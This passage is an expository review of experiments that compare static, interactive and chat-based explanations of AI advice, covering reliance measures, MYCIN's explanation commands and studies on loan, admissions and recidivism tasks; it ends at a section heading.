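# Experiments comparing interactive and conversational explanations with static explanations

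## What is compared and how the results are measured

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science concerned with showing people why a model produced a particular output. It matters most when a person makes the decision with a model's advice, such as a loan officer or doctor who can reject the model's recommendation. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called overreliance. A good explanation should increase appropriate reliance and reduce overreliance.

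A static explanation is a text or picture that stays the same whatever the reader wants to know. An interactive explanation can be changed or queried by the user, for instance by altering an input and seeing the new prediction. A conversational explanation is an interactive one that the user queries through dialogue, which may run on fixed menus and templates or on a language model of the kind behind ChatGPT. Researchers have compared these forms in controlled experiments to learn whether interaction helps people tell good advice from bad, and whether explainers built on language models make people accept bad advice more often. The answers depend a good deal on what each study measured.

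### One refusal, explained four ways

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), participants judged loan applications, each listing eleven features, such as income, loan size and whether the applicant has a credit history. In an invented example, the applicant has a decent income, wants a fairly large loan and has no credit history. The model estimates a 35% chance that she is creditworthy and recommends refusal, but the loan officer, reading the same form, was inclined to approve.

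The simplest explanation the officer might see next is a fixed bar chart of feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input pushed the prediction up or down. SHAP is the usual method for computing them. The chart starts from the model's average prediction, say 69%. The missing credit history subtracts 34 points and the size of the loan subtracts 9. Her income adds 6 and the other eight features add 3 in total, which brings the prediction to 35%. SHAP adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. In principle, it reveals the features to the model one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each feature with the average change in the prediction when it is added. Software usually approximates this average. The chart shows the officer that credit history had by far the largest effect, but it doesn't show whether a smaller loan would have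 been approved, and she can't interact with it to find out.

An explanation dashboard puts several views behind tabs. The one He and colleagues built has five. The first three show the SHAP chart, a partial dependence plot of how the model's predictions change in general as one feature varies, and the path through a decision tree that leads to the recommendation. The fourth gives a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change to the input that would change the prediction. For this applicant, that might be having a credit history, with everything else unchanged. The fifth lets the user edit the application and run the model again. A dashboard like this is therefore partly interactive, although dashboards often serve as the "static" baseline in comparisons with chat.

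The editing function can also be offered on its own, as a form whose values the officer can change. If she cuts the loan by a third, the prediction might rise from 35% to 41%, which is still a refusal. This is a what-if query, in which the user picks a change and the software returns the outcome. A counterfactual works the other way, with the software searching for a change that flips the outcome. What-if queries let users test a hunch, but they need to have one worth testing. Both kinds of answer describe only the model. Even if the model would approve this applicant with a credit history, the lack of one does not necessarily make the applicant a bad risk.

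The chat versions present the same material through conversation. In the simpler one in the loan experiment, the user clicks buttons to pick a broad topic and then a question, such as which features mattered most, and gets the chart or sentence that the dashboard would have shown. The user can stop after seeing two different explanations. A variant steers users towards the three features they gave as reasons for their own first decision. In the most elaborate version, the user types any question, and GPT-4 chooses which of the five explainers to run and writes up the result in prose. The dashboard and all the chat versions use the same five explainers. This is a strength of the design, because a chat compared with a single SHAP chart would differ in the amount of information as well as in form. The GPT-4 version is a partial exception, since the model elaborates on what the explainers return.

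### Why participants decide twice

In most of these experiments, the participant decides each case alone, then sees the AI's recommendation with whatever explanation their group receives, and decides again. This two-stage procedure comes from older psychological research on how people use human advisers, and it is now close to standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used a two-stage or multi-stage procedure.

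The first decision is needed to distinguish following the advice from happening to agree with it, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Suppose an officer never looks at the AI's recommendation and is right 70% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. Her answer matches the AI's in 70% of cases when the AI is right and in 30% when it is wrong. She would therefore appear to accept right advice far more often than wrong advice, even though she read none of it.

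Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) raise two objections to this procedure in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. In many real decisions, people don't form an independent verdict before they see the model's output, and people may cling to an answer they have already given. The paper also re-analyses an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues that compared this procedure with showing the advice from the start. When participants decided first, they followed the advice less often and their final answers were less accurate. If the same holds for loans, a two-stage experiment understates how often people would follow the AI in ordinary use, including when its advice is wrong.

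### The four ratios

Two decisions and one piece of advice per case give researchers enough to compute four ratios. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, set them out in these terms:

- Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions
- Switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI
- RAIR, relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right
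- RSR, relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept their own right answer ÷ cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

Schemmer and colleagues developed RAIR and RSR. The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. They discard the four in which the person's first decision agreed with the advice, because those cases don't show whom the person relied on. In the remaining four, RAIR is the proportion of cases with right advice in which the person switches to it, and RSR is the proportion of cases with wrong advice in which the person resists it. Someone who always knew when to switch would score 1 on both.

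The agreement fraction is the crudest of the four because it includes cases in which the participant's initial answer already matched the advice. The switch fraction excludes those cases, but Raees and Papangelis point out that neither fraction measures whether the advice was good. A participant with a switch fraction of 0.8 may have judged the advice well or accepted it uncritically.

RAIR and RSR are better measures, but they are calculated from few cases. In the loan experiment, each participant judged ten applications, and the AI was wrong on three of them. A participant's RSR is therefore based on at most three cases, and on fewer if their own first answer to any of those was also wrong.

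The two ratios also have to be read together. Discrimination, in the sense that matters here, is how much more often a person accepts right advice than wrong advice. RAIR is the rate of accepting right advice after a disagreement, and 1 − RSR is the rate of accepting wrong advice, so

discrimination = RAIR − (1 − RSR) = RAIR + RSR − 1.

A person who switches on the toss of a coin has a RAIR of 0.5, an RSR of 0.5 and a discrimination of zero.

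### How accuracy can rise while judgement stands still

Accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right, is the most common measure; 16 of the 22 experiments in the review report it. It can mislead, because it can rise even when people get no better at telling whether the AI is right. Suppose a person disagrees with the AI in 30 cases, and the AI is right in 20 of them and the person in 10. With a static display, the person switches to the AI's answer half the time, whether the AI is right or wrong, and makes 15 correct decisions. With a chat, the person switches 80% of the time in both kinds of case and makes 18 correct decisions.

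| | Static display (switches 50%) | Chat (switches 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| RSR | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0 |
| AI right in 20, person in 10: right after switching | 10 | 16 |
| AI right in 20, person in 10: right after keeping own answer | 5 | 2 |
| Total right | 15 | 18 |
| AI right in 10, person in 20: right after switching | 5 | 8 |
| AI right in 10, person in 20: right after keeping own answer | 10 | 4 |
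| Total right | 15 | 12 |

In the first mix, where the AI is right in 20 cases and the person in 10, the total rises from 15 to 18 because the person gives way more often to an AI that is right more often than they are. They have become no better at telling right advice from wrong, but a study that reported only accuracy would count the rise as a success for the chat. Giving way every time would have produced a total of 20. If the AI were instead right in 10 cases and the person in 20, the same change in behaviour would lower the total from 15 to 12.

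Let q be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, and s the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer, regardless of who is right. The person's final answer is then right in a share (1 − q) + (2q − 1) × s of the disagreements. More switching raises accuracy if q is above one half and lowers it if q is below. In a task with two possible answers, q is above one half exactly when the AI is more accurate across all cases than the unaided person. Schoeffer and colleagues prove a similar result for decisions in which the advice is visible from the start. If people cannot tell right advice from wrong, and the AI is right more than half the time, expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of advice they follow and never exceeds the AI's accuracy.

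An individual can still exceed that ceiling by luck. If the AI is right on seven of ten decisions, a person who follows seven of its recommendations, chosen at random, outperforms it about 18% of the time.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the shortfall into two losses. Discrimination loss is the gap between the person and an ideal decision-maker who switches equally often but picks the best cases for it. Reliance loss is what that ideal decision-maker still loses by switching too often or too rarely. We can apply this to the first mix if we assume, for simplicity, that an ideal reader of the forms could sort every case correctly. The static user switches 15 times. Fifteen perfectly placed switches would give 25 right answers, so of the 15 that are missing, 5 come from switching too rarely and 10 from switching in the wrong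 cases. The chat user switches 24 times, where the best possible result is 26 right answers, and so loses 4 answers to switching too often and 8 to switching in the wrong cases. For both users, most of the shortfall is discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues also reasonably object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance. It requires people to follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, a standard they can meet only with hindsight. Suppose that, for applications like this one, the AI is right nine times in ten and the officer six times in ten, and nothing on the form shows which cases are the exceptions. Following the advice is then the sensible choice every time, yet the tenth case will still count as overreliance in the ratios. Schemmer and colleagues concede a similar point when they call a score of 1 on both ratios a theoretical goal, because nobody can detect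 an AI's random errors. A low RSR therefore doesn't prove that people chose foolishly. A change in RSR between two interfaces, for the same cases and the same AI, is much easier to interpret.

Published results show the two ratios diverging. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations that included examples gave a RAIR between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than explanations based on features alone, and an RSR between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than no explanation at all. The figures can't simply be subtracted because the comparison groups differ, but the pattern resembles that of the chat user in the table.

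The experiment that introduced the ratios had better results. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help, and half of them also saw which words had influenced the model. RAIR was 29.6% without this highlighting and 38.9% with it, while RSR barely differed (71.9% and 69.5%). By the formula above, discrimination rose from about 1.5 points to about 8. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half, slightly worse than the participants managed alone, so indiscriminate switching could not have raised accuracy. Still, the rise in RAIR only just reached the conventional threshold for significance (p = 0.05), and the highlighting may still have lowered RSR, although the drop was not statistically significant.

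A more direct check, which too few studies run, is to test whether explanations have a different effect on following right advice than on following wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does this for explanations in natural language. Adding them raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the paper warns against reading this gain as improved discrimination between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the test found no measurable difference between the effects on following right and wrong advice (p = 0.387).

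### Understanding, tested and self-reported

Many experiments measure understanding separately from reliance, because a person can rely on a model sensibly without understanding it, or understand it well and still follow it too often. Objective tests of understanding use tasks that have a right answer. In one such task, participants predict the model's output on a new case. For example, a loan officer who understands how heavily the model weighs credit history should predict a refusal for an applicant without one. Other tasks are to name the features that matter most to the model or to find its errors. Finding errors is closest to what appropriate reliance requires, because someone could predict every output of a model without recognising any of its mistakes.

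To test understanding, He and colleagues asked participants for the three features that had most influenced their own decision, and scored the list against the SHAP ranking for that case. The top feature in the ranking is worth 11 points and the bottom one 1, features listed first count for more, and the total is scaled so that a perfect list gets 1. Under the usual formula for this kind of score, three features picked at random would average about 0.59, so a middling score is weak evidence of understanding. A more serious problem is that the question concerns the participant's own reasons. A participant who understood that the model relies on credit history, but thought it was wrong to do so, would get a low score for understanding.

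Rating scales measure perceived understanding by asking participants how much they agree with a statement such as "I understand how the system works." These scales are easy to use and somewhat informative, but they cannot detect the illusion of explanatory depth, which is the belief that one understands how something works better than one does. A smooth conversation seems likely to produce that illusion.

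Self-reports are also an imprecise measure of reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how far they relied on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they took its recommendation (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. When a study has both a questionnaire and a record of decisions, the decisions are better evidence of reliance.

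### Who sees which interface

In a between-subjects design, each participant uses only one interface. The loan experiment used this design, with five groups of 61 or 62 people: one with no explanation, one with the dashboard and one for each of the three chats. The weakness of the design is that participants differ before the experiment starts. Among those who saw the dashboard or a button-driven chat, a general tendency to trust automation affected every rating of understanding, whichever interface they used. Random assignment spreads such differences across the groups, but they still add noise that can hide small effects.

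A within-subjects design gives the same person the static chart for some applications and the chat for others. Because each participant serves as their own comparison, researchers need fewer participants. However, what people learn from one explanation can carry over to the other. An officer who has spent ten minutes asking the chat about credit history still knows the answer when the static chart appears. Researchers can reverse the order for half the participants, which balances the effect of order but does not remove what people have learned. In a study of explanations, that learning is part of what researchers want to measure. Using the two-stage procedure does not determine whether a study is within-subjects, because the procedure compares each person's first and second answers, while different people may still see the chart and the chat.

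## Why interaction was expected to improve decisions

Users could question a computer's advice decades before SHAP charts existed. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists built expert systems, programs that reach conclusions by applying rules collected from human specialists. One of the best known was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began developing in the early 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. It asked the doctor questions about the patient, worked out which organism was probably responsible and recommended drugs. During the consultation, the doctor could type WHY or HOW instead of answering.

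### The commands WHY and HOW

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, by finding rules that could reach that goal and checking their conditions. Each unresolved condition became a new goal, which MYCIN pursued by applying more rules or asking the doctor a question. The program recorded these goals as a tree. The WHY command moved up the tree from the current question to the goal it served, and the HOW command moved down from a conclusion to the evidence for it.

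*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a sample consultation between a doctor and a program. The program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program shows the rule it is trying to apply. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), it is rod-shaped, and it can grow with or without oxygen. If the infection also began outside hospital, the program can conclude, with a certainty of 0.8 out of 1, that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria. The doctor types WHY again, and the program shows its next goal, which is to identify the particular organism within that family. The doctor then types HOW to see where the claim about oxygen came from, and the program gives the number of another rule. When the doctor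 asks the same about the stain, the program answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

MYCIN's answers showed the rule the program was using, translated into English by templates. A doctor who saw that a rule was medically wrong had therefore found a real fault in MYCIN's reasoning. A SHAP chart lacks this advantage because software computes it separately, after the model has made its prediction.

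One of the original purposes of interactive explanation was to help people find faults in a program's reasoning. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by MYCIN's developers, traces the program's WHY command to a debugging tool that displayed the current rule in programming code. The team realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. A 1973 essay by Gorry, who worked on a similar program for kidney disease, then persuaded them that experts must be able to see the steps and facts behind a conclusion to correct any mistakes.

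But the developers also list persuasion among their reasons for wanting explanations, along with understanding, debugging, education and acceptance. Persuasion and correction can conflict. An explanation that helps a doctor find mistakes should reduce overreliance, while one that makes the advice more convincing may increase acceptance of both right and wrong advice. In the team's survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for such a system. This shows that physicians wanted explanations, but not which of the two effects the explanations would have had on them.

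MYCIN also accepted typed questions, which it interpreted largely by looking for keywords. It could not hold a conversation because it took no account of earlier exchanges, so each question had to make sense on its own. Its developers found that simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on what the user knew and what had come before. *Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989) described edited traces of a program's rules as helpful for debugging but of limited value to most users. By then, research was moving towards dialogues in which the user could influence what the program explained.

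### Explanations on request and explanations on display

*The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, from the mid-1990s, observes that researchers had taken the need for explanations for granted since MYCIN, without a theory of why anyone would use them. In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat (1999) reviewed experiments that partly answered this question. They concluded that well-designed explanations improved performance and learning, and that people wanted them when the output looked odd, when they wanted to learn, or when they lacked specific knowledge needed for the problem.

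In their review, Gregor and Benbasat recommend showing explanations automatically where this is unobtrusive, and otherwise putting them behind hypertext links, because people don't use explanations that take too much effort to get. Everett (1994), in *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, gave 260 students a simulated expert system for a manufacturing problem and compared optional with automatic explanations. The results indicated that having to press even one key could affect whether a student looked at an explanation.

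In an experiment comparing a chat with a chart, the chat can help each person who uses it more than the chart would and still produce a smaller average gain if fewer people use it. Suppose that reading an explanation raises a person's accuracy by 6 points, and that 80% of people read one that appears automatically but only 30% open one they have to request. The average gains are 4.8 and 1.8 points. Even if the requested explanation helps twice as much because it answers the reader's own question, its average gain is only 3.6 points.

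In an experiment reported in *Explanation from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* (Gregor, 2001), people used an expert system's explanations more when the problem required them to cooperate with the system. People who used explanations more also solved problems better, but this is a correlation. The explanations may have helped, or capable and motivated people may both consult more explanations and solve more problems. Randomly assigning people to an interface avoids this ambiguity, provided that the analysis includes those who never asked anything.

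If people ask for explanations mainly when advice surprises them, as the finding about odd-looking output suggests, on-demand explanations may not prevent overreliance. People would rarely question wrong advice that looks reasonable, which is the kind they are most likely to follow. An automatic explanation would still appear in those cases, although people might not read it.

### How little a static explanation can add

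Interest in interaction revived partly because static explanations of machine-learning models often did little to improve decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear recent example. In the study, 27 master's students had to work out the missing panel in grids of shapes. They answered each puzzle alone, could revise their answer after seeing the AI's, and could revise it again after seeing an explanation. Depending on the puzzle, the explanation was either a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the model or a few lines of reasoning written by a language model. The students rated their confidence from 1 to 5 at every stage.

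| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Mean confidence | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Accuracy rose when participants saw the AI's answer and did not rise further when they saw the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation. A more detailed analysis of 206 trials found that explanations did not improve accuracy whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. Accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation when the advice was wrong, and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right, a change well within the range expected by chance.

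The sample was small and Cohen and colleagues ran no power analysis beforehand, so they are right to be cautious about the absence of an effect. People also received the explanation only after they had settled on an answer twice. Confidence rose by only 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and some of that rise could come from seeing the puzzle a third time, since no group got a third look without an explanation.

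A larger experiment in the same paper avoids both of these problems of sequence by having each student use only one form of support. It had 100 students, 20 in each group, and the AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. Accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and no additional information significantly improved on the AI's answer alone. Students who read the language model's reasoning agreed with the AI in 84.2% of cases when it was right. When it was wrong, they found the correct answer in 16.2% of cases, the lowest rate of any group with AI support. The differences between groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

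A static explanation improved students' decisions in the paper's third experiment, which counts against the idea that such explanations fail because they are static. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, again with an AI that was right six times in ten. Students scored 48.5% with the AI's answer alone and 72.5% with a fixed explanation from a language model, well above the AI's own accuracy. With the explanation, they accepted the AI's right answers more often (89.2% against 62.5%) and were also more likely to answer correctly when the AI was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%).

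These explanations were not interactive, but they were written arguments about written problems, so readers could check them line by line against the question. Cohen and colleagues suggest this shared format as one reason the results differed from those for the visual puzzles, but also note that the model, the quality of the explanations and the task all differed. The LSAT result at least shows that an explanation can help people catch errors without interaction. Advocates of dialogue have to show that it adds something beyond a fixed explanation that readers can check.

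### What practitioners asked for

*Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) reports half-hour interviews with 26 people who had used SHAP or a similar explanation method. Fourteen were medical doctors who also did research with diagnostic models, and 12 were policy researchers who studied models of financial decisions such as loan approvals. Twenty-five disliked being unable to converse with the explanation, 24 disliked being unable to follow up on it, and 23 wanted to ask questions of their own. The paper gives both 24 and 25 as the number who wanted explanations in the form of a dialogue. Many pictured the model as a colleague whom they could ask for the reasons behind a decision. One said they would use such tools far more "if only it were like a free-flowing dialogue".

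The interviews are good evidence of frustration with the existing tools, but not that dialogue improves decisions, since Lakkaraju and colleagues didn't test a dialogue system. The interviewees were comparing software whose faults they knew with software they had to imagine. They were also mostly describing research into how models behave, and a doctor with a patient waiting may want something else.

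Their more specific requests suggest that dialogue was partly a stand-in for other improvements. Twenty-four of the 26 wanted to generate explanations without having to learn and write commands, which a screen with buttons would also allow. The same number complained that they couldn't tell how accurate an explanation was. A chat doesn't solve that problem and could hide it, because a language model can put an inaccurate SHAP score into a friendly sentence without correcting it. Twenty-three wanted software that remembers the context and takes follow-up questions, which is the only one of these requests that really depends on dialogue.

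### The chain from conversation to better decisions

The theoretical case for interaction depends on four claims. People explain things to each other in conversation, so conversation should also suit them when they deal with a machine. Users need different things from an explanation, and a fixed display cannot meet all of their needs. Asking questions fills gaps in a user's mental model, their working idea of how the AI reaches its outputs. And a user with a better mental model will notice when the AI is wrong. An experiment could support one of these claims while refuting another.

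The argument from human conversation owes most to Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Miller criticized most researchers in the field for relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation and ignoring a large body of research on how people explain things to each other. In that research, explanation is a social act. People answer a particular listener's question, and they select a few causes to suit what the listener already knows. *Cooperative problem solving and explanation* (1995) had similarly based its framework for expert systems on studies of people solving problems together.

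Conversation can be natural without being the best way to check a machine, and people also mislead each other in conversation. Researchers could test whether the conversational form helps by comparing a dialogue with a page that contains the same answers in the same words. If people who read the page did as well as those who had the dialogue, the conversational form would be adding nothing.

Some evidence suggests that needs differ, even for one person over time. Robertson and Swartz, who collected questions from students learning to use a spreadsheet program, found that beginners first needed to know about plans and the structure of the subject, and only later about the structure of particular tasks. The ambiguous questions put to MYCIN also suggest that needs differ. But these differences favour interaction only if they are large. If nearly every loan officer wants to know which features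 mattered and what would reverse the decision, a good static page can answer both questions. An experiment could collect everyone's questions beforehand and then give each person a fixed page of answers, either to their own questions or to someone else's. If people did better with answers to their own questions, the advantage would come from the match between question and answer, since neither group has a dialogue.

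To test whether asking questions fills gaps in people's understanding, researchers need to measure that understanding objectively before and after the explanation. Participants might predict the model's output for several new applicants, spend ten minutes with either a dialogue or a static explanation, and then predict again. Both groups need equal time, because a longer session gives people more chance to learn, whatever the form of explanation. Researchers could also check whether people improved most on the topics they had asked about. If a participant asked only about income and got no better at predicting its effect, any overall improvement came from something other than the questions.

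The claim that understanding a model exposes its errors is the one most often assumed and the hardest to satisfy. A loan officer may learn that the model recommends refusal because it subtracts 34 points for a missing credit history. To recognise the refusal as a mistake, she also needs information the model lacks, such as the applicant's ten-year record of paying rent on time. Researchers could test the claim without dialogue by teaching one group thoroughly how the model works, teaching the other nothing, and comparing their discrimination scores. If the trained group did no better, a dialogue that only improved understanding wouldn't help on that task either.

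Because the claims depend on each other, moderate effects at each step can produce a very small final effect. Suppose a dialogue raises scores on a test of understanding by 10 points, and each of those points adds 0.3 points to discrimination, for a final gain of 3 points. Individual discrimination scores are based on only a few cases, so they vary widely, perhaps with a standard deviation of 35 points. An experiment with 60 people per group would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 18 points, but would almost certainly miss a difference of 3 points. Every claim could therefore be true even if a study of that size found no significant effect on decisions.

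### Reasons to expect no benefit, or harm

The opposite prediction also has a respectable theory behind it. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. Participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how a device worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell because writing the explanation revealed gaps they hadn't known about. Rozenblit and Keil named this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for devices than for facts, procedures or the plots of films. One cause they proposed is that people mistake what they can work out when an object is in front of them for what they already know.

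A chat could produce the same confusion, because users can get the reason for any prediction within seconds and may mistake that access for understanding. Explanations of AI can create the illusion even without a chat. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues gave non-technical users a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP scores for individual predictions, first in a supervised study with 40 people and then online with 107. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it. In their loan experiment, He and colleagues use the same illusion to explain one result.

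Both theories therefore predict that people will say they understand the model better after a conversation with it. The theories differ on whether those people will do better on a test and whether they will reject more of the wrong advice.

The original experiment also suggests that it matters who does the explaining, because ratings fell when people had to produce an explanation themselves. Most conversational explainers only require users to read an explanation, so they leave out the step that exposed the gaps in people's understanding. A dialogue that made users state their own reasoning could expose those gaps. This is part of the appeal of evaluative AI, in which the software offers evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation.

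Asking questions also takes effort. Composing a question, reading the answer and deciding what to ask next takes much more effort than Everett's single keystroke. Someone judging loan applications for a fixed fee has little reason to do this ten times. A person who feels sure of the answer has even less reason, and in the first of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, an explanation made people more sure.

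Users also have to know what to ask. An officer who suspects that the size of the loan caused the refusal can ask about it, and she will get a correct and perhaps satisfying answer about an effect of 9 points. If she doesn't think to ask about credit history, she won't learn that the applicant lost 34 points because of it, which the bar chart would have shown her. The software could suggest questions or choose the explanation itself, as 17 of the 26 practitioners wanted, but each choice it makes for users takes away some of the control that was supposed to make interaction useful. If it makes all the choices, users are getting a static explanation in several parts.

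## Experiments with displays that users can change

The simplest way to explore how a model behaves is to edit its input and see how the output changes, which requires no dialogue. Researchers have given users such controls for university admissions, criminal risk predictions, bird photographs and mushrooms. For hotel recommendations, they gave users a clickable hierarchy of reasons. In the admissions experiment, people with the controls learned more about the model. In the experiments that scored people's decisions as right or wrong when they had a model's help, the controls made no measurable difference.

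### Learning how an admissions algorithm works

The main evidence that interaction improves tested understanding comes from Cheng, Wang and colleagues' *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019). They asked 199 people, recruited online, to study an algorithm that sorts applicants to a master's programme into strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept. The algorithm was a linear model, which multiplies each of an applicant's fifteen attributes by a weight and adds the results. The researchers trained it on 100 invented applicants whom two of them had classified by hand.

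A control group saw only a list of the attributes. The other four groups each used a different display, which was either interactive or static and either open ("white-box") or closed ("black-box"). People using an interactive display could change any attribute and see the new decision, while those using a static one could only browse a fixed set of applicants. The open displays also had a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision.

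Everyone then took a quiz of 12 questions, with a bonus for right answers. In five questions, participants predicted the algorithm's decision on an applicant or picked which of three applicants had the best chance. In four, they chose which of several changes would help an applicant most. In the remaining three, they predicted what would happen if an attribute with a hidden name, such as "Unnamed Attribute 1", went up. The names were hidden because most people would guess that better grades help, even if they had learned nothing about the algorithm.

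The group averages below follow from the paper's regression results.

| | Quiz score (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Minutes spent | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Static, closed | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Static, open | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, closed | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, open | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

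Guessing would earn roughly 4 points, so the control group had learned very little. Both interactive groups, even the one with the closed display, did better than both static groups.

Cheng and colleagues report that interaction added 2.06 right answers and 4.75 minutes. The group averages give smaller gaps, of 1.5 to 1.8 answers and a little over 4 minutes. The regression would produce the published figures if it had counted the control group, who got no explanation, together with the static closed group. The comprehension result still holds after correction, since the smaller gaps are more than three times their standard error. The effect on self-rated understanding is less certain, because it shrinks from 0.51 points to about 0.4, which is close to the threshold for statistical significance.

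A bigger doubt is that the interactive groups may have learned more because they studied for longer. If we divide each group's gain over the control group by the extra minutes it spent, the static groups gained about 0.5 right answers per minute and the interactive groups slightly more than 0.4, so interactive users did not learn faster. Everyone was free to take as long as they liked, so the interactive controls may have kept people studying, which would be a real benefit. But a static lesson that held people's attention for ten minutes might have taught them as much.

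People could apparently still use the display during the quiz, since Cheng and colleagues describe the time as spent using the interfaces to answer the questions. If so, interactive users could have answered some questions by entering the change and reading off the result. That would show that the tool is useful for finding things out, but not that its users had formed a mental model they could apply without it.

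Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not match their quiz scores well. Showing how the algorithm worked raised scores but not self-rated understanding, perhaps because the chart made people aware of how complicated the calculation was. People with more technical experience rated their understanding higher but did not score higher. Trust hardly changed in any group. Some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making such decisions at all, and showing how it worked would not change that.

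### Predicting what defendants will do

Cheng and colleagues' participants never had to decide whom to admit, so the experiment cannot show whether understanding the algorithm would have helped them decide. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision*, tested decisions directly, with 1,296 online participants in each of three tasks. In the first, called ICPSR after its data source, participants predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date. In the second, which used data from COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool for American courts, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, called BIOS, they read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options, such as surgeon or teacher.

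Participants each judged 20 cases, ten that resembled the data Liu and colleagues had used to train the model and ten that did not. In the two recidivism tasks, the researchers trained the model only on older defendants, so the unfamiliar cases were defendants under 25 (ICPSR) or 26 (COMPAS). In BIOS, the unfamiliar cases were short biographies. The researchers thought people might be better at catching the model's errors on unfamiliar cases. People working without AI help compared with the model as follows.

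| | Familiar cases: people | Familiar cases: AI | Unfamiliar cases: people | Unfamiliar cases: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| COMPAS | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| BIOS | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The static display showed the model's prediction and used colour to mark which features pushed the prediction in each direction. The interactive version also let users change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, and updated the prediction after each change. It also listed the numerical weight of each feature. Its users therefore had more information as well as more control, which should have given them an advantage.

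Liu and colleagues divided the participants in each task into six groups of 216. One group never had AI help. The others practised on five or six examples with either the static or the interactive display, then made their 20 decisions with no help, the static display or the interactive display. Nobody who practised with the static display later got the interactive one.

Interaction did not improve accuracy in any task, on familiar or unfamiliar cases. In BIOS, participants were more accurate when they saw the AI's predictions while deciding (p < 0.001), but accuracy did not differ significantly between static and interactive displays. In the recidivism tasks, no group differed significantly from any other, including the one without AI, so static help had no detectable benefit for interaction to increase.

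Interaction didn't reduce overreliance either. On ICPSR, the group that had the controls throughout agreed with wrong predictions most often, though not significantly more often than the group with static help throughout. Participants made only one decision per case, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated. Comparing the groups is still fair because participants were randomly assigned, so coincidental agreement should be about as common in each group.

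The median participant in the interactive groups took 12 minutes, compared with 7 in the other groups. Even so, people in both recidivism tasks were more likely to call the AI's help useful when they had the controls, although their decisions were no better.

A pilot study with 15 students, who thought aloud as they worked, gives some idea of why. Some used the controls only when the researchers prompted them, while others used them at great length. One tried them on the first few examples to see where the model's decision changed, then felt no need to continue. Another knew how the controls worked but not what to do with them. Liu and colleagues responded by adding a video demonstration and a running count of how often each participant used the controls, so participants in the main experiment had more guidance than the students.

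### Whether interaction confirms what users already believe

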